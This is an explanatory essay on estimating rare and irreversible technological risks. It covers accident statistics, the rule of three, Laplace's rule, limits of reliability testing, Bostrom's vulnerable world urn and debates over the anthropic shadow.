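# How to judge rare, irreversible technological risks without learning from accidents after deployment

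## Why ordinary learning from accidents fails for rare and irreversible harm

Most technologies became safe gradually, through use. Engineers design against the failures they can foresee. When some products still fail in use, investigators find out why, and engineers change the design or the operating manual to remove the cause. Post-deployment feedback is what people learn from a technology's failures and successes once it is in use.

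Learning from accidents requires that failures happen often enough to study, and that someone survives to study them and try again. Everyday technology meets these requirements so easily that they are hard to notice, but some risks do not meet them. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) argue in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that historical statistics give no reliable estimate of most extreme technological risks, "from biotechnology to cyber-risks". After the worst of these, such as a catastrophe that ends civilisation, there would also be no second attempt.

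### The cycle in commercial aviation

Airlines come close to the ideal case for learning from accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights and eight fatal accidents in 2025. Over the five years to 2025, there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million a decade earlier. The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, makes states responsible for investigating accidents and reporting their findings, which often concern things that someone can change. For instance, rigid obstacles near runways probably turned several recent survivable accidents into fatal ones, and airports can remove such obstacles.

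Better engines and better training would also lower the accident rate, so its fall does not prove that investigation caused it. People learn very little from a crash that nobody investigates properly, however many flights there are. IATA looked at investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the reports as the treaty requires, and only 19 per cent in Africa.

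### Rarity and irreversibility

Learning from accidents fails when harm is rare because there are too few events to estimate a rate. It also fails when harm is irreversible, because there is no second attempt in which to apply lessons from the first event. Discussions of catastrophe often involve both problems, but they are different, and it helps to consider cases with only one of them.

Airliner crashes are rare per flight but fairly common per year because there are so many flights. IATA's figures imply about thirty fatal accidents in five years, enough to estimate the true rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end. A crash is irreversible for the people on board, but aviation can recover from it because investigators, manufacturers and other aircraft remain.

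Reactor meltdowns have been too rare for anyone to estimate their rate precisely. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry overview, counts three significant accidents (Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011) in a little over 20,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per 7,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. With only three events, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one accident in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000. The total also depends on how accidents are counted. Three reactors at Fukushima suffered core damage, so Sornette and colleagues give the historical total as three to five events.

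Society could still respond to each of these accidents. Chernobyl killed 30 people within three months and did serious harm to health and land, but it left regulators and engineers in place. Formal reviews followed all three accidents, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, one of several reforms listed in its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*. Sornette and colleagues found that the worldwide rate of nuclear incidents, most of them far smaller than a meltdown, fell by about 70 per cent after Chernobyl.

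When accidents are rare, regulators can't check whether a correction worked. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, reports that the data were too few to judge whether the reforms after Fukushima had made accidents less likely. An airline regulator can expect to see within a few years whether a change has helped, but a nuclear regulator may not have enough data to judge this within a career.

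Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, observes that trial and error shaped human attitudes to danger, but that the errors (wars, plagues, industrial disasters) never decided the long-term fate of the species. The historical record contains no catastrophe that ended civilisation, and if one happened, nobody would be in a position to learn from it.

Learning from accidents fails for irreversible harm even when the harm is likely. Suppose a technology had a one-in-three chance of ending civilisation at its first large-scale use. That is a very high failure rate by any engineering standard, yet no one would learn from the failure. More operating experience gradually solves the problem of rarity but not that of irreversibility, because each additional trial could cause the harm that prevents any further trials.

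### Per use, per year and over a lifetime

A probability means little without its unit, because the same risk can be stated per use, per lifetime or per year across an industry. Aviation statistics usually give the risk per use, such as one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. At that rate, someone who takes a thousand flights in a lifetime has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of being on a flight with a fatal accident. The world's airlines together make 38.7 million flights a year, so they would average about seven fatal accidents annually, and a year with none would be very surprising.

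For dangers that persist whether or not anybody performs a particular act, the natural unit is the year. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in each year, and the years are independent of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one year, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance of getting through all *n* years. If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *n* is 100, that chance is about 90.5 per cent, so the risk over the century is about 9.5 per cent. Over a thousand years, the risk is about 63 per cent. A yearly risk that seems negligible can therefore be large over the period people care about. The calculation assumes that *p* stays constant, but it probably will not for a changing technology.

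The same conversion applies to a fleet of reactors. The World Nuclear Association gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design limit for core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The International Atomic Energy Agency listed 417 reactors in operation worldwide in July 2026. If each had exactly that risk, core damage would be expected somewhere in the world about once every 24 years.

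None of these measures includes the size of the loss. The usual remedy is to multiply probability by deaths, but Hansson (2005) objects in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that there can be moral reasons to treat one risk as more serious than another with the same expected deaths. For example, a 1 in 10 chance that ten people die and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thousand die both come to one expected death. People would also be likely to discover the first risk sooner. If each risk is run ten times, the probability that the disaster happens at least once is about 65 per cent for the smaller disaster and about 1 per cent for the larger.

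### Weinberg's trans-science

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, named this predicament in *Science and trans-science* (Weinberg, 1972). He used the word "trans-scientific" for questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". These are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language, but science has no practical way to settle them.

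One of his two leading examples is low-level radiation. If the effect on mice were proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted for the public, would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Confirming this directly by experiment, at 95 per cent confidence, would require about eight billion mice.

The other example is a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts had calculated its probability from trees of component failures, with results such as 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg thought such calculations suspect because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way the reactor might fail, and because the result is too small to check. A direct check would mean building, say, 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even that might be inconclusive, because if the figure were right, one would expect a single accident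 in those 10 million reactor-years, with a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. All the commercial reactors in history have so far accumulated about 0.2 per cent of that operating time.

Experts agree that catastrophe would follow if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped and no other safeguard worked. Weinberg classed this as a scientific question. He classed the question of whether all the rods could ever fail together as trans-scientific, and found that experts with sound credentials disagreed about it.

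In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) suggest that people trust engineers partly because experience keeps testing what engineers claim. Bridges stand and phones connect, for example. People give the same trust to engineers' claims about meltdown rates, but reactors are so few and so varied that testing those claims statistically would take thousands of years. Downer and Ramana conclude that the official figures deserve much less authority than they have. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the reactors are dangerous, since a number that nobody can verify may still be correct.

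A reply to Weinberg's paper in the same journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. Questions about reactor accidents are of the second kind, because enough reactors running for enough centuries would settle them, as Weinberg himself allowed. Waiting would not settle the same questions about a catastrophe that ends civilisation, because the equivalent experiment would need a thousand civilisations and an observer who outlived the ones that failed.

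### Probability and confidence

In the 1980s, Weinberg slightly revised the boundary of trans-science in *Science and Its Limits* to cover events whose probability is itself highly uncertain. This relies on the difference between the chance of an event and confidence in the estimate of that chance, which people tend to blur when they talk about risk.

Two probability estimates can be equal even when we are much more confident in one than the other. If a coin has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses, we estimate a 50 per cent chance of heads, and ten more tosses will hardly change that estimate. We would also estimate 50 per cent for a stranger's coin that might be weighted, because we have no better information, but ten tosses might change that estimate a great deal.

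Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, credit two risk analysts, Kaplan and Garrick, with the formal proposal in 1981 to replace the single failure rate with a probability distribution over possible rates. The wider the distribution, the less certain the rate. An analyst who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million should put next year's chance of failure at about 1 in 2,000, nearly all of it from the 1-in-1,000 possibility. In practice, according to Pasman and Rogers, competent assessors' estimates for the same installation can differ by orders of magnitude.

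Weinberg's later essay, *Science and Its Limits*, shows how experience narrows the distribution of plausible accident rates. After Three Mile Island, the world's light-water reactors ran for some 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate were one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would have been only 22 per cent. The essay therefore concludes with 78 per cent confidence that the rate is lower. (Strictly, 78 per cent is the chance that at least one melt would have occurred at that rate.) Another 15 years without a melt, with 500 reactors running, would have given 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than one per 3,000 reactor-years. The essay says that time "annihilates uncertainty" about the probability of accidents. This works for reactors because people survive a meltdown and can keep recording how often accidents happen.

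Confidence is necessary in both directions. Whoever wants to build a technology needs grounds for believing that the risk is small, and whoever wants to stop it needs grounds for believing that the risk is real. Weinberg saw a difficulty on each side. No finite experiment can prove a thing harmless. Yet once the public begins to discuss an unlikely accident, the accident can come to seem far more plausible than the experts who first described it intended. He believed that this had loaded American reactors with one safety system on top of another, and on the whole he approved. Soviet engineers had gone the other way. They judged the worst accident incredible and for years built their pressurised-water reactors without containment shells. (Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of another type, had no such containment when it burned in 1986.)

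People who underestimate or overestimate a rare risk do not quickly learn their mistake from experience. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, a century without one is still likely, and people who thought the risk was zero will feel vindicated. A society that gives up a harmless technology out of fear will not find out that it was harmless.

Any confidence about such risks must therefore come largely from indirect evidence: survival records, the failure histories of other technologies, near misses, calculations from component failures, natural processes that have already produced conditions like those in the feared experiment, tests and simulations, and deployment in small steps. When all of these leave the probability uncertain, someone still has to decide and needs a rule for doing so.

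## What a record without catastrophe can show

The simplest evidence that a dangerous technology is safe is that it has not yet caused a catastrophe. Such a survival record may cover one technology over a period of use, or many technologies over their history. Its value as evidence depends mainly on how many times a catastrophe could have happened.

### The rule of three

Suppose a technology goes through *n* independent trials, each with the same chance *p* of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high and *n* is large, this chance is tiny, so a clean record is a good reason to think that *p* is lower. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made the record less than 5 per cent likely. To find the borderline value, set

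(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred trials without a catastrophe rule out risks above about 3 per cent per trial, and it takes a thousand to rule out risks above 0.3 per cent.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 80 or so years since then counts as one trial, the record alone rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A yearly risk of 3.7 per cent would mean about a 98 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century.

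The record doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near that high, but it is weak evidence for distinguishing between lower risks. A yearly risk of 1 per cent would have given a 45 per cent chance of 80 years without nuclear war, and a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would have given a 92 per cent chance. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. But over the next century, the higher figure means a 63 per cent risk of nuclear war and the lower one less than 10 per cent.

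This calculation treats all the years alike, even though only the United States had the bomb for the first four and some later years included false alarms of attack. If the risk has changed a lot, the older years are weak evidence about the present.

The phrase "95 per cent confidence" is also easy to misread. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that it means a record this clean would turn up at most 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound. Calculating that chance requires a prior, the probability someone gives to each possible rate before looking at the record.

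### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed a prior in which every chance of failure from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before the first trial. Under this prior, after *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next one also succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If each year is a trial, then after 80 years without nuclear war the chance of one next year is 1 in 82, or 1.2 per cent.

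This is only a third of the 3.7 per cent from the rule of three, which gives the highest rate still reasonably consistent with the record. Laplace's rule instead gives an average over all possible rates, weighted by how plausible each one is given the record. Someone who starts with Laplace's prior should end up 95 per cent sure that the yearly risk is below 3.6 per cent, which is almost the same as the bound from the rule of three.

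Laplace's prior also gives a 55 per cent chance of nuclear war within the next century. Compounding 1.2 per cent a year would overstate this at 71 per cent, because each further year of peace would be a reason to lower the annual estimate.

The weak point is the prior. Before the first year, it puts the chance of nuclear war in that year at one half, which hardly anybody believes. Someone with good reasons to trust deterrence would start much lower and end much lower. When there are many failures to count, the data soon swamp such differences, but Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures the conclusion can depend heavily on unjustified details of the prior. (They propose conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and compute the most pessimistic conclusion.)

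### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even this requirement allows roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure from a single system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether anyone could show that a particular program met such a requirement.

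They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and they began with a prior that favours no rate over any other. If the program has then run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours. (The formula is roughly Laplace's rule for continuous time. Applied to nuclear weapons, it gives even odds of another 80 years of peace.)

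Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior was unrealistic, so they also considered an observer who already had some faith in the program. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the program has even odds of running for a million hours, the observer in their example must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test. The test raises this to 50 per cent, so nearly all of the observer's confidence, even if justified, came from something other than the test.

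Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, and the rest are rare and slow to find. In one command and control system, testers had to run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure to reach the 40th failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

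The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A single copy of a system with a mean time to failure of a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing. Butler and Finelli got the same figure for ten copies of a system ten times as reliable, and they noted that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. One failure is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. By the rule of three, showing a mean time to failure of a billion hours at 95 per cent confidence would take about 340,000 years of running without any failure.

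Engineers could try to get round this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, joint failures should be extremely rare. But Butler and Finelli showed how a clean record could support this assumption even when it was false. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would think the system several hundred times more reliable than it was. When other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

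Testing can be practical for systems that act rarely in use but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years rather than a million. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of realistic trials, and time matters only because most systems can't be sped up for testing. When trials are scarce, a more cautious approach is to avoid depending on reliability that can't be proven. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that told assessors never to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

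### The self-driving car

Fatal road accidents are common across a country but rare per mile, so they are a good test of how much a record without deaths can show. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20 per cent, the same cars would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

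The first of these distances is now within reach. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But those miles include a fatal crash. In September 2025, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's car may well have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. With one death in the record, the same standard of proof requires about 435 million miles.

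More common harms are much easier to measure. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, an American insurers' research institute found that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over 50 million miles. Clubic adds that Waymo has still driven too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. It seems reasonable to expect that a car with far fewer injury crashes will also kill fewer people, but this is an inference from injuries that the record of deaths alone cannot yet establish. Waymo's comparison also covers only city streets, and its software has changed as the miles accumulated, whereas the RAND calculation assumes an unchanging car.

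Companies could gather these miles only by putting cars on the road and accepting that some people might die. That risk is tolerable when each failure kills a few people at most, and when human drivers would have killed some people over the same distance.

### The argument from past technologies

Many people extend this reasoning from one technology to all of them. They argue that humanity has survived gunpowder, dynamite, electricity, nuclear fission and genetic engineering, so it will probably survive the next invention too.

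Many past technologies frightened well-informed people, and civilisation survived them all. A good version of this argument also includes a reason for that record. When technologies caused harm, people usually noticed and adapted, for example with brakes, building codes and treaties. On this view, catastrophe is possible, but anyone who expects it from a particular technology should explain why that one is different. If there have been 1,000 important technologies so far and none ended civilisation, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at about 1 in 1,000.

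The same rule is much less reassuring over a longer period. It gives about a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe from the next 100 technologies and a 50 per cent chance from the next 1,000. These aren't serious estimates, because Laplace's prior also implies that the first technology, perhaps a stone axe, had a 50 per cent chance of ending civilisation. But they show that long-term confidence needs some reason beyond the count, such as a belief that most technologies could not cause a catastrophe even in principle.

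That belief is probably true, but it undermines the count. The argument depends on technologies being exchangeable, meaning that nothing known about the next one makes it more or less dangerous than the others. If zips and bicycles could never have ended civilisation, surviving them is no evidence about technologies that could. If only five past technologies had that potential, Laplace's rule gives the sixth a 1 in 7 chance of catastrophe, and with so few cases that figure depends mostly on the prior.

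Littlewood and Strigini described a small version of this problem, in which software companies trusted a new product because their development method had always worked. Even if the products were exchangeable, a short run of successes would leave a considerable chance that the new one would fail. The new product might also differ from the old ones in some important way. Littlewood and Strigini asked, for instance, whether building an automatic landing system was similar to building the computerised flight controls of a modern airliner, and they knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar enough. An optimist can include every tool, while a pessimist can define the class so narrowly that it contains no past cases.

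The argument also assumes that danger does not grow with power. The largest bombs of the Second World War before Hiroshima had the force of roughly ten tonnes of TNT, and by 1961 the Soviet Union had tested one of about 50 million tonnes. Centuries of surviving smaller explosives could not have shown whether people would survive bombs this powerful. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but his experience was with conventional explosives, which were the wrong reference class for an atomic bomb.

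A technology can become more powerful without becoming more dangerous. Airliners have become larger and faster, and flying has become safer. But engineers had many crashes to learn from, so aviation is a poor guide to a technology whose first serious accident could be irreversible.

Finally, the argument assumes that enough time has passed for harm to appear. Asbestos typically causes cancer decades after people breathe it in, so its early users could honestly report that it seemed safe. A survival record shorter than the delay between cause and harm is worth very little. Most of the technologies that might plausibly threaten civilisation are also young. Nuclear weapons are about 80 years old, and practical methods of editing genes are much younger. (In addition, only survivors can compile a record of this kind, which may bias it.)

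### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent what they have discovered.

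The hypothesis, as Nielsen quotes it, is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which describes the world today, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out forbidden acts, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

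Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but scientists in the 1930s could not have known that making a bomb would be so hard. The great obstacle is getting the nuclear material, not the energy, since Nielsen calculates that electricity equal in energy to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. Nature might have made the material easier to get, and Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

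Nielsen adds the example of an imaginary planet that is vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sands are magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Ordinary fires could not burn there, so the inhabitants would have no experience of fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight. The inhabitants would have a perfect survival record until they made that discovery.

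One objection to the urn is that it assumes blind draws from fixed contents, much like the optimistic argument it opposes. Inventors usually know roughly what they are looking for, and they can choose to look elsewhere. Nielsen accepts that search is directed but argues that directed search can find dangers that chance has missed. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, so its failure to trigger a destructive process doesn't show that the process would be hard to trigger. A weapon designer who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous arrangements.

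Another complaint is that no number of safe draws could refute the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, since the black ball may always come later. This is fair, and it applies equally to Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, that black-ball capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe per powerful technology is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 1,000. After 100 such technologies without a catastrophe, they should still give the 1 in 1,000 figure a 47.5 per cent chance of being right. Nielsen considers the question open and thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the world is not vulnerable. The survival record gives little reason to be confident either way.

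The strongest objection is that technologies also supply protection, so how dangerous a new one is depends on which others people already have. A new pathogen, for example, is much less dangerous to a society that can detect outbreaks early and make vaccines quickly. Nielsen similarly argues that whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of its hosts, as well as on the laws of physics. If protection generally keeps pace, a long series of increasingly powerful technologies need not end in disaster.

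Whether protection keeps pace with danger depends on the order of invention, because a vaccine developed years after a pathogen comes too late for the people the pathogen has already killed. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen thinks current markets won't do this on their own. Much of the benefit of safety goes to people who never pay for it, so companies have too little reason to provide it.

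## Whether survivors can trust a record they had to survive to read

People can never find a catastrophe in their planet's past that killed everyone on it, because no one would have survived to look. Some physicists and philosophers conclude that a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, or even no evidence at all. If they are right, even the modest bounds from the rule of three are too optimistic for catastrophes of this kind. Most of the debate concerns natural disasters, which have a much longer record than any technology, but the same logic applies to both.

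### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered events that could destroy the Earth without human help. One was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They thought the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years gave a false sense of security about how rare such events are. If vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, almost every planet would be dead, but anyone able to ask the question would live on a planet that had escaped and would find no such event in its past. They concluded that human survival "does not even seem to rule out" this possibility.

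In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the same reasoning to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, which might or might not kill everyone. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that nobody can observe because they end with no observers. Ćirković and colleagues argued that it leads people who rely on past frequencies to systematically underestimate how likely lethal events are.

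In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, and life has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 planets with life, 50 would have no eruption in a given period, and five would have one and survive it. Only five of the 55 surviving planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their record for that period, although the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) quotes them as writing that, for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

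### Planet formation dates

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on the Earth's own survival. No other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than twice that age. This is good evidence that planet-destroying events are rare, but it does not show that vacuum decay is rare. The light from a distant vacuum decay would arrive at the same moment as the destruction, so nobody could see it beforehand.

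For vacuum decay, they used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. To find how many observers should expect a given formation date *t*, Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied the rate at which habitable planets formed at that time by

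e^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *τ* is the average time before a catastrophe strikes a given region. A small *τ* makes a planet as late as the Earth very unlikely. They ruled out values below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, and below 1.1 billion years at 99.9 per cent.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that this works only for catastrophes that also prevent planets from forming. An asteroid, for example, cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. If the danger begins when a planet forms and then stays constant, early and late planets are equally likely to last until observers evolve, so the Earth's formation date cannot be used to estimate the danger. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy the region where a planet was going to form. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom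 thank Kent for spotting loopholes and base their final limit on vacuum decay.

Their limit does not apply to disasters that become possible only through new technology, and they gave nuclear war and engineered microorganisms as examples. (It can apply to particle colliders, if nature already produces similar collisions.)

### The survival of the human species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance that a species lasts at least *t* years is e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared the likelihood of survival this long at various rates with its likelihood at a very low baseline rate of 1 in 100 million per year.

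A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 would make 200,000 years of survival a million times less likely than the baseline risk does, so "An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" treats higher risks as almost impossible. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would make that survival only ten times less likely, which is a much weaker reason to reject the figure. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the same tenfold threshold gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

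They then asked how much the anthropic shadow could distort these limits. They assumed that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or writing, before it can study its own past. If extinction were common and the step could happen at any time, most species that reached it would have done so early, before disaster struck, so their records would be short. Suppose the step takes a million years on average but species typically last only a thousand. The rare species that succeeded would typically look back on about a thousand years, not 200,000. In this model, the bias can at most double the limits, however slowly observers tend to emerge.

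The record becomes worthless only if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing of human development seems to depend partly on chance. The fossil record also supports low extinction rates. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and there have been only about 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. The existence of human observers depends much less on those histories.

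None of this puts a useful limit on the risk from a new technology. The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined since the record began, and people have had nuclear weapons for about 0.04 per cent of the past 200,000 years. If a technology introduced this year carried a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the earlier record would be the same.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction, Kennedy's lower figure implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for all natural causes combined. Both inputs are guesses, but the natural record is not evidence that they are too high.

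### Thomas's supervolcano

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. People should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

Thomas's main example simplifies the one that Ćirković and colleagues used. One person lives in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance *P* of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a chance *Q* of surviving any eruption. Jack, the *n*th person, knows *Q* and wants to estimate *P*. He works out from the geological record how often eruptions have occurred. Thomas claims that if *n* is large, Jack should be confident that *P* is close to this frequency, just as he would be confident about a coin's chance of landing heads after tossing it many times and counting the heads.

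An analogy with a fishing net suggests the opposite. If Sarah's net has six-inch holes, she will catch only fish longer than six inches, so she will learn little about smaller fish from her catch. Jack seems to be in the same position, since he could never have found a fatal eruption in his past. But Thomas adds a second version, in which someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. If Sarah knows this, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

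Jack's survival is like the large holes in the second version. Given that he is the *n*th person, he was bound to find no fatal eruptions, but the fact that an *n*th person exists is evidence about *P*. If eruptions were frequent and usually fatal, life would probably have ended before his generation.

Thomas then imagines that Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Whenever his dog Gemma sees heads, there is a known chance that she will bark, but she stays silent throughout. Jacob has counted the heads, so her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin, though it would have suggested that there were few heads if he had not counted. If *Q* is the chance that she stays silent after any one head, her chance of staying silent after *k* heads is *Q*ᵏ, whatever the coin's bias. In the same way, once Jack knows that there were *k* eruptions, the chance that life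 survived them all is *Q*ᵏ, whatever the value of *P*.

Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues were right that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but overlooked that survival is itself evidence of a low rate. When a survivor takes both into account, the two effects cancel.

### The cancellation in numbers

Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 20 per cent or 60 per cent, and Jack initially thinks these are equally likely. Half of all eruptions kill everyone. The table gives the expected results after two periods for 100 planets of each kind, counting eruptions whether or not anyone is left to see them.

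| | No eruptions | One eruption | Two eruptions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-risk planets | 64 | 32 | 4 | 100 |
| Low-risk planets with survivors | 64 | 16 | 1 | 81 |
| High-risk planets | 16 | 48 | 36 | 100 |
| High-risk planets with survivors | 16 | 24 | 9 | 49 |

Jack is alive after two periods. Life survives that long on 81 low-risk planets but only 49 high-risk ones, so before looking at the geological record he should lower his estimate of the chance that his planet is high-risk from 50 per cent to 38 per cent.

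He then finds evidence of exactly one eruption. Among planets with survivors, 20 per cent of the low-risk ones and 49 per cent of the high-risk ones have had exactly one, so the discovery should raise his estimate of the chance that his planet is high-risk. Of the 40 planets where life survived exactly one eruption, 24 are high-risk, so his new estimate should be 60 per cent.

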